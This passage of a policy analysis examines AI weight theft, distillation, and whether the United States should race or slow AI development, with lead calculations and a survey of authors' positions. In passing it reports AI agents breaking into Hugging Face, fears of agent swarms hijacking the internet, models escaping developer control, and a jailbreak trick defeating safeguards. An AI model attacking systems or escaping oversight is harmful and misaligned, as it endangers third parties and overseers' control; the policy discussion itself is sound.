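The agencies list the models that each company copied and the skills it wanted, such as software engineering and step-by-step reasoning. Their most serious claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence of how much the companies wanted the data but weaker evidence of how much it helped them. Transformer pointed out in July that nobody outside the company knew how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas.

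Some of the dates don't fit either. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until 29 September 2025, and DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models, or may have described the period loosely. The accusation could still be true, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on its details.

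Moonshot denies that K3's improvement came from distillation and credits its own architecture. In October, the commentator She Zongming wrote on the Chinese news site ifeng that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even though American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. This counts against the strongest version of the agencies' claim. But K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, so the newer model may also have benefited from that data.

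If rivals can get most of a model's ability through its public service, guarding the weights looks less valuable. Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of how much distillation leaves out. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5's outputs. scaling01 estimates that K3 scored 155.5 on the ECI and Fable 5 scored 160. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, stealing Fable 5's weights would have saved about four months of work. Both scores are uncertain by a few points, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

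Competitors also can't distill a model that its developer keeps to itself. The more a company holds back its best models, the more of its lead depends on protecting their weights. If the agencies are right that Chinese developers rely on copying, blocking distillation would slow those developers and give them more to gain from theft.

### A rival that steals every six months

A calculation with invented numbers shows how repeated thefts affect a lead. Suppose a rival steals the leader's best model every 6 months, needs 1 month to put it to use, and otherwise advances at half the leader's speed. When the rival starts using a stolen copy, it is 1 month behind because the leader has kept advancing. The gap then widens by half a month every month, reaching 4 months just before the next copy comes into use, for an average of 2.5 months.

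In general, if thefts come *T* months apart, each copy takes *d* months to put to use, and the rival's own speed is a fraction *r* of the leader's, then

largest gap = *d* + (1 − *r*)*T*

average gap = *d* + (1 − *r*)*T*/2

Without theft, the same rival would fall another half a month behind every month. If it started 7 months behind, it would be 13 months behind after a year. A single theft would cut the 7-month gap to 1 month, but the gap would be back to 7 months a year later. Security is therefore worth having even if it only makes thefts rarer. With one theft a year instead of two, the average gap rises from 2.5 months to 4.

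The stolen model may also speed up the rival's research. The table measures the gap in months of progress at the leader's original pace.

| Effect of the model on research | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Makes the rival 50% faster | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Doubles the rival's speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubles both sides' speed | 2 | 8 | 5 |

If only the rival speeds up, the gap shrinks to at most the time needed to put a stolen copy to use. But the leader has the same model, and usually more chips to run it on. If both sides go twice as fast, the rival is still between 1 and 4 months behind on the calendar, but each month now brings twice as much progress. A stolen research model therefore narrows the gap in ability only if it helps the rival more than it helps the leader. That could happen if the rival's own tools were poor. Export controls make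 it less likely by limiting how many copies the rival can run.

Half speed may be too low an estimate for China. The measured gap has not grown steadily since 2023, which suggests that Chinese developers have moved about as fast as American ones, perhaps with the help of distillation. A rival that keeps pace without stealing weights would need only one theft to go from 7 months behind to 1 and stay there. The calculation also assumes that the rival can improve a stolen model as easily as one it trained itself, which is doubtful if it doesn't know how the stolen model was trained.

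### Theft of a model that can automate research

Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research without people, just as that research is about to accelerate. He considers the lead a safety margin. He writes that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable amount of time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one to two months would leave it in a race with "no room at all to get safety right".

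Suppose the leader finds a dangerous fault in its newest model and needs four months to fix it. If it stops work on new models and its rival advances at half speed, the leader loses two months of its lead. A developer that started seven months ahead would still have a five-month lead, but one with the 2.5-month average lead from the earlier example would have only half a month left. A theft during the pause would remove that too, because the stolen model would not fall behind while the leader's work on new models was stopped.

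By this standard the United States lacks a comfortable margin even if nobody steals anything. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default, but most of the recent measurements put them three to eight months ahead. Theft could still cut the lead from a few months, which is enough time to fix some problems, to the one or two months he fears most. But a secure lead over China would not be enough on its own, because a company that stopped for four months might be overtaken by a domestic competitor.

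In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in early 2027. Agent-2 has tripled the pace of research at the leading American company. Later, when the company finds signs that a more advanced model is misaligned, its Chinese rival is only about two months behind, which is the main argument against slowing down. Abiri cites the scenario to illustrate how leaked weights can eliminate a safety advantage. Because it is a fictional forecast, it can show how a theft might matter but not how likely this is.

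AI research in 2026 had not reached Aschenbrenner's worst case or, based on the published evidence, the pace of the scenario. OpenAI said in September that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. People still chose the tasks, and nearly all research projects take far longer than four hours.

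These figures suggest that someone who stole a 2026 model would get a useful assistant but still need researchers. They don't show how much faster the research went, because a laboratory can complete twice as many small tasks and still wait weeks for a large experiment to finish. However, the success rate doubled in seven months, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Security that takes several years to build would protect that model only if work on it has already begun.

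### Findings that would show a stolen copy matters little

The clearest such finding would be that Chinese developers keep pace after American companies have shut down most distillation. That would mean they can reach the frontier without copying, and that stealing weights would save them only a few months. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a first sign of this. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese model with a new base model, trained entirely after the defences improved, that stayed within about three months of the frontier on private benchmarks.

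Open releases offer another test, since they give everyone the weights a thief would have. If weights were a large part of what it takes to build the next model, companies with plenty of chips should catch up quickly once a strong model's weights are public. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by late July 2026. Amazon, which has far more computing power than Moonshot, released its open-weight model Ergo in December, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. This hints that having a strong model's weights gives a company little of the skill needed to train a better one. The evidence is weak, though, because Amazon designed Ergo to be cheap and may never have tried to build on K3.

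How much of a lead a stolen copy removes also depends on whether a shortage of chips for experiments limits research more than a shortage of researchers does. Laboratories could test this by giving teams the same model but different numbers of chips. If the teams with few chips barely sped up, a thief short of chips would gain little from even a very capable research model, and export controls would protect much of the lead after a theft.

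Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group working on how laboratories could reach SL5, argues in *Security* that security would still matter even if China caught up completely, because two evenly matched countries have more reason to sabotage each other once AI systems do much of the research. A laboratory that loses a few weeks at that point might never catch up.

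## Why the same verdict leads some to race and others to hold back

Suppose two advisers both expect Chinese spies to copy America's best model soon after its training ends, leaving the United States only a month or so ahead. One wants the country to speed up under military guard, and the other wants it to stop. Both can be reasoning well, because their advice also depends on what they think the model would do, what China wants it for, and whether the two governments could make a deal.

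### The beliefs that decide the matter

The most important factor is probably how dangerous the model is to its own developer. If the model might escape the developer's control, the developer has a reason to hold back even if nobody can steal the weights. If it reliably does what its owner wants, theft mainly gives a rival the same power, and racing to build it first looks much more attractive. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's plan for a government takeover of the leading labs depends on AI remaining controllable, as well as on rapid progress and decisive military stakes. Dubach thinks research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

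People also disagree about how a rival would use the model. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991, when the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons. He also fears that a dictator with obedient robot police could never be overthrown. He admits he does not know what China's leaders intend, but considers the risk too great.

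Others doubt that a better model leads so directly to conquest. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that a country also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers to turn a model into a fleet of drones. Someone who agrees with him might consider theft a serious commercial loss but see no reason to race.

An American pause achieves more if China depends on copying American models, because it then holds China back too. In July 2026 Anthropic argued that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation could bring China within a few months of the frontier but not let it catch up. Aschenbrenner was less confident in 2024, when he thought Chinese chips might be good enough and that China could build power stations faster than the United States.

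The value of a short lead depends on its purpose. Aschenbrenner considers a lead of a month or two useless as a safety margin, but thinks a few months might decide a war if AI were improving very fast. Someone who believes that making AI safe will take decades would find even a two-year lead too short.

Finally, a government has less reason to hold back if it expects its rival to break any agreement. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments take the danger seriously, they will also see that falling months behind could be permanent, so each will fear that the other is about to abandon the treaty and race ahead. He would rather the United States gain a lead first and use it to impose rules, as he says it did when it offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for limits on weapons. MIRI thinks governments could enforce an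 agreement by tracking chips.

The table gives the main authors' answers. A dash means that the author's argument about theft does not turn on the question.

| Author | Danger to the model's own maker | What a rival would do with it | Could the rival get there alone? | Value of a short lead | Would the rival keep an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Extreme, but manageable with enough time | Dominate other countries and entrench its rule | Perhaps, but stealing is easier | Possibly decisive in war, too little for safety | Very unlikely |
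| Andreessen | Small (inferred) | – | – | – | – |
| Amodei | Serious, but the right choices can make it very small | Dominate democracies and repress its own people | It could not overtake without American chips | Sets how far the US can slow down | Perhaps on narrow issues, with verification |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Severe once AI does AI research alone (inferred) | Dominate other states | Yes, though sabotage could delay it | Could become overwhelming, so rivals would attack first | Perhaps, with threats and inspections behind it |
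| MIRI | Human extinction | Risk losing control of it too (inferred) | Yes, with a gap of about six months | Too short to make superintelligence safe | Yes, with inspections and enforcement |
| Brundage | – | – | – | Companies won't give it up for security (inferred) | – |

Aschenbrenner and MIRI agree more than their advice suggests. Both think superintelligence could be disastrous for whoever builds it, and that a lead of a few months is too short to make it safe. They disagree mainly about whether China would keep an agreement and how long the safety work would take. If Aschenbrenner came to believe that inspections could work and that the safety work would take twenty years, he would have little reason to race.

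### What each author would advise if nobody could steal the weights

Even if a developer could keep its weights from every spy without hindering its research, rivals could still train their own models, distil the developer's public ones and sabotage its data centres. None of these authors has addressed exactly this case, so their views on it can only be inferred from their other arguments.

The risk of theft explains more about how Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race than about why he wants it to. If weights could not be stolen, he would still want the country to lead, because he thinks superintelligence would be decisive and that China could build larger data centres. He would also still want to guard training methods. But he would lose much of his case for putting the weights under government protection, and the country would no longer face the choice he fears between handing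 the model to China and waiting for better security.

Andreessen's advice would not change even if labs could protect their weights perfectly, since there is little reason to lock AI up if it is ordinary mathematics. He made his remark about penetrated labs in a thought experiment that treated AI in 2024 like atomic technology in 1943, and then called every part of it absurd. According to Fortune (2024), he objected that "AI isn't nukes, it's math", opposed nationalising AI companies and wanted companies and open-source developers to be free to pursue the technology. Fortune adds that he was mainly mocking OpenAI's turn towards secrecy.

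His business partner Ben Horowitz bases his argument more directly on theft. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a summary published by the two men's investment firm, says that keeping secrets was "always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. But Horowitz also wants American open models because the most widely used models will spread their makers' values, a reason that would hold even if security were perfect.

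Amodei would want to slow down whether or not weights could be stolen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind, and neither is theft. One is that AI has been speeding up the development of AI since about the summer of 2026. The other is the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Perfect security against theft would not stop a developer's own agents from attacking other people's systems. He would also keep export controls, since they are meant to stop China from training its own models.

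Theft affects how much Amodei thinks democracies can slow down. Bauschard reports that in the September essay, Amodei would let them slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A theft that cut the lead from seven months to one would reduce the permitted slowdown by the same amount. Perfect security would therefore make his advice more cautious, though his rule would stay the same.

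If weights could be kept secure, MIRI's advice would hardly change, because its main worry is losing control of a superintelligence, which could happen even if nobody stole it. Security would make the agreement MIRI proposes easier to enforce, since a government could keep existing models in a few places that inspectors watch. But a guarantee that America's lead would last might make the US government less willing to give it up.

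Hendrycks and his co-authors would also keep their strategy if weights couldn't be stolen, as long as rivals could still see a project and sabotage it. Under that strategy, states threaten to sabotage each other's projects because they fear domination, and a state that can't steal a winning model has more to fear. Terrorists stealing the weights would no longer be a concern, but deterrence would fail if the same defences kept out foreign spies and saboteurs.

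Brundage is the exception, because his argument is about theft. If security were perfect, his goal would be met and he would have no reason to recommend spending more on security. His advice about protecting weights gives little indication of how fast he would want developers to go once the weights were safe.

### Anthropic's combination of lead and pace

In 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States should both stay ahead and slow down. In May its *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, set a goal of keeping American models 12 to 24 months ahead. It said this might be possible if the government closed loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation attacks. In June Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. He warned that a country three years behind in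 AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

In September Amodei added a three-step plan for slowing down, though the steps need not happen strictly in order. Companies would first give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with attention to how each side could check the other. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By November he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

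The parts of this plan are meant to support each other. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to skip safety tests and make governments afraid to regulate. It also expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. It doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful, noting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are better evidence about protection against misuse than about a developer's ability to control a superintelligence.

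Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly proposes extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, while developing ways for countries that distrust each other to verify an agreement.

A simple calculation shows when a country can keep a lead and slow down. Measure the lead *L* in months of progress at the leader's normal speed. Suppose the rival moves at a fraction *r* of that speed and the leader slows to a fraction *s*. If *r* is greater than *s*, then

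time until the rival catches up = *L*/(*r* − *s*)

If *r* is no greater than *s*, the rival never catches up. The table compares a lead of seven months, an 18-month lead from the middle of Anthropic's range, and the one month that might remain after a theft.

| Lead | Rival's speed | If the leader stops | If the leader goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Same as the leader's normal speed | 7 months | 14 months |
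| 7 months | Half | 14 months | Never catches up |
| 18 months | Same | 18 months | 36 months |
| 18 months | Half | 36 months | Never catches up |
| 1 month | Same | 1 month | 2 months |
| 1 month | Half | 2 months | Never catches up |

Export controls and slower development can be compatible, because if the controls slow China, the United States can slow down too without falling behind. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

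But the plan needs a lead that the United States does not yet have. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. If a rival kept moving at full speed, stopping completely for that long would use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. Most recent measurements put the lead at three to eight months. Chip controls also take time to work, because China can keep using the chips it already has.

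*2028* is also weak on theft. Its three recommendations cover chip loopholes, distillation and the export of American AI, but none is about stopping spies from stealing weights. In his June essay, Amodei does call for strong security standards for weights and for companies to work with the government against major attackers. Without these measures, a single theft could undo years of export controls, at least until the stolen model became outdated.

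### Whether racing and pacing conflict

Chinese critics say Amodei wants cooperation and containment at the same time. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry took the September essay as evidence that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. The ministry has its own interest in ending chip controls, but its reaction matters because the third step of the plan needs China's consent.

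*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, giving up throttling in exchange for pacing. Anthropic also sees the American lead as leverage, but in the favourable scenario in *2028* that lead keeps growing, which Salib and Goldstein expect China to refuse. The two positions are compatible only if the United States is willing to trade some of its lead for Chinese restraint, and Anthropic has said much more about extending the lead than about what to give up.

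A large lead could also provoke a conflict. Bauschard cites FP Analytics's warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that the winning country's AI will obey it. Amodei can reply that careful development reduces the risk of losing control and that Chinese developers may not take that care. This position is consistent, but it depends on American companies being careful enough.

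Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, much longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project would therefore pause AI research first and try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the project would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. That fallback is close to what Amodei recommends now. He and the project disagree mainly about whether to try for a deal before or after settling into a managed race, and that disagreement depends heavily on how long alignment will take.

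EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that Amodei thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that it would last. He preferred national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. These measures don't require China's trust, though they may make that trust harder to win.

Critics who favour racing attack the other half of the plan, as Leavy (2026) does in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. On current measurements, this answer supports a slowdown of months, but not a complete stop of several years by the United States alone.

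Anthropic also stands to gain from both a slowdown and chip controls. A company in first place may well like rules that slow everyone down, and chip controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to let someone else set the pace, but it does not make the argument for slowing down wrong. Amodei's proposals would also give governments power over Anthropic.

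### If the weights are safe

Confidence in security, like the expectation of theft, can lead to opposite policies. A government that trusts its defences may race because it expects to keep any lead it gains, or wait because its rival can't catch up during a pause by copying the model.

Aschenbrenner uses both arguments. He wants secure labs so that the United States can build a long lead and then "cash in" part of it, perhaps by delaying for six months to work on safety. A lead would make such a delay possible but would not guarantee it. Competing American companies might use the time to try to overtake each other, and a government that had just gained a great military advantage might prefer to extend it. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company will sometimes give up a little time, but this is weak evidence that a country would give up much more.

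Some people therefore doubt that better security is good. *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* questions the consensus in its favour and begins with a hypothetical world where anyone can easily steal any model. Developers there would have little reason to pay for expensive training runs, since rivals could take the results, while perfect security would restore the reward for being first.

This incentive seems weak now. AI companies and their suppliers spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres even though outside assessments put the security of leading developers around SL3. A company can still expect to profit after a foreign spy service copies its model, because the theft usually doesn't take away its customers. Theft matters more to a government that wants a military lead, and better security might make such a government more willing to pay for a race.

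Securing American models would also affect China, which would have to spend more on its own research and chips if it could no longer count on copying them. It might negotiate or attack because it expected to fall behind. Its choice would depend partly on whether the United States offered it anything better than second place.

*Implications of the AI security gap* notes that strong security would hold back capabilities work along with safety research, so it might also slow the leader. Someone who wants slower progress could therefore support strict security even without believing it would keep out every spy. A supporter of racing has to weigh the lost speed against the value of a lasting lead.

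Racing and pausing can both fail if a country wrongly trusts its defences against theft. If it races, it gives its rival a more capable model than the rival could have built. It may instead pause and learn months later that its rival has been using a stolen copy of its model to build the next one.
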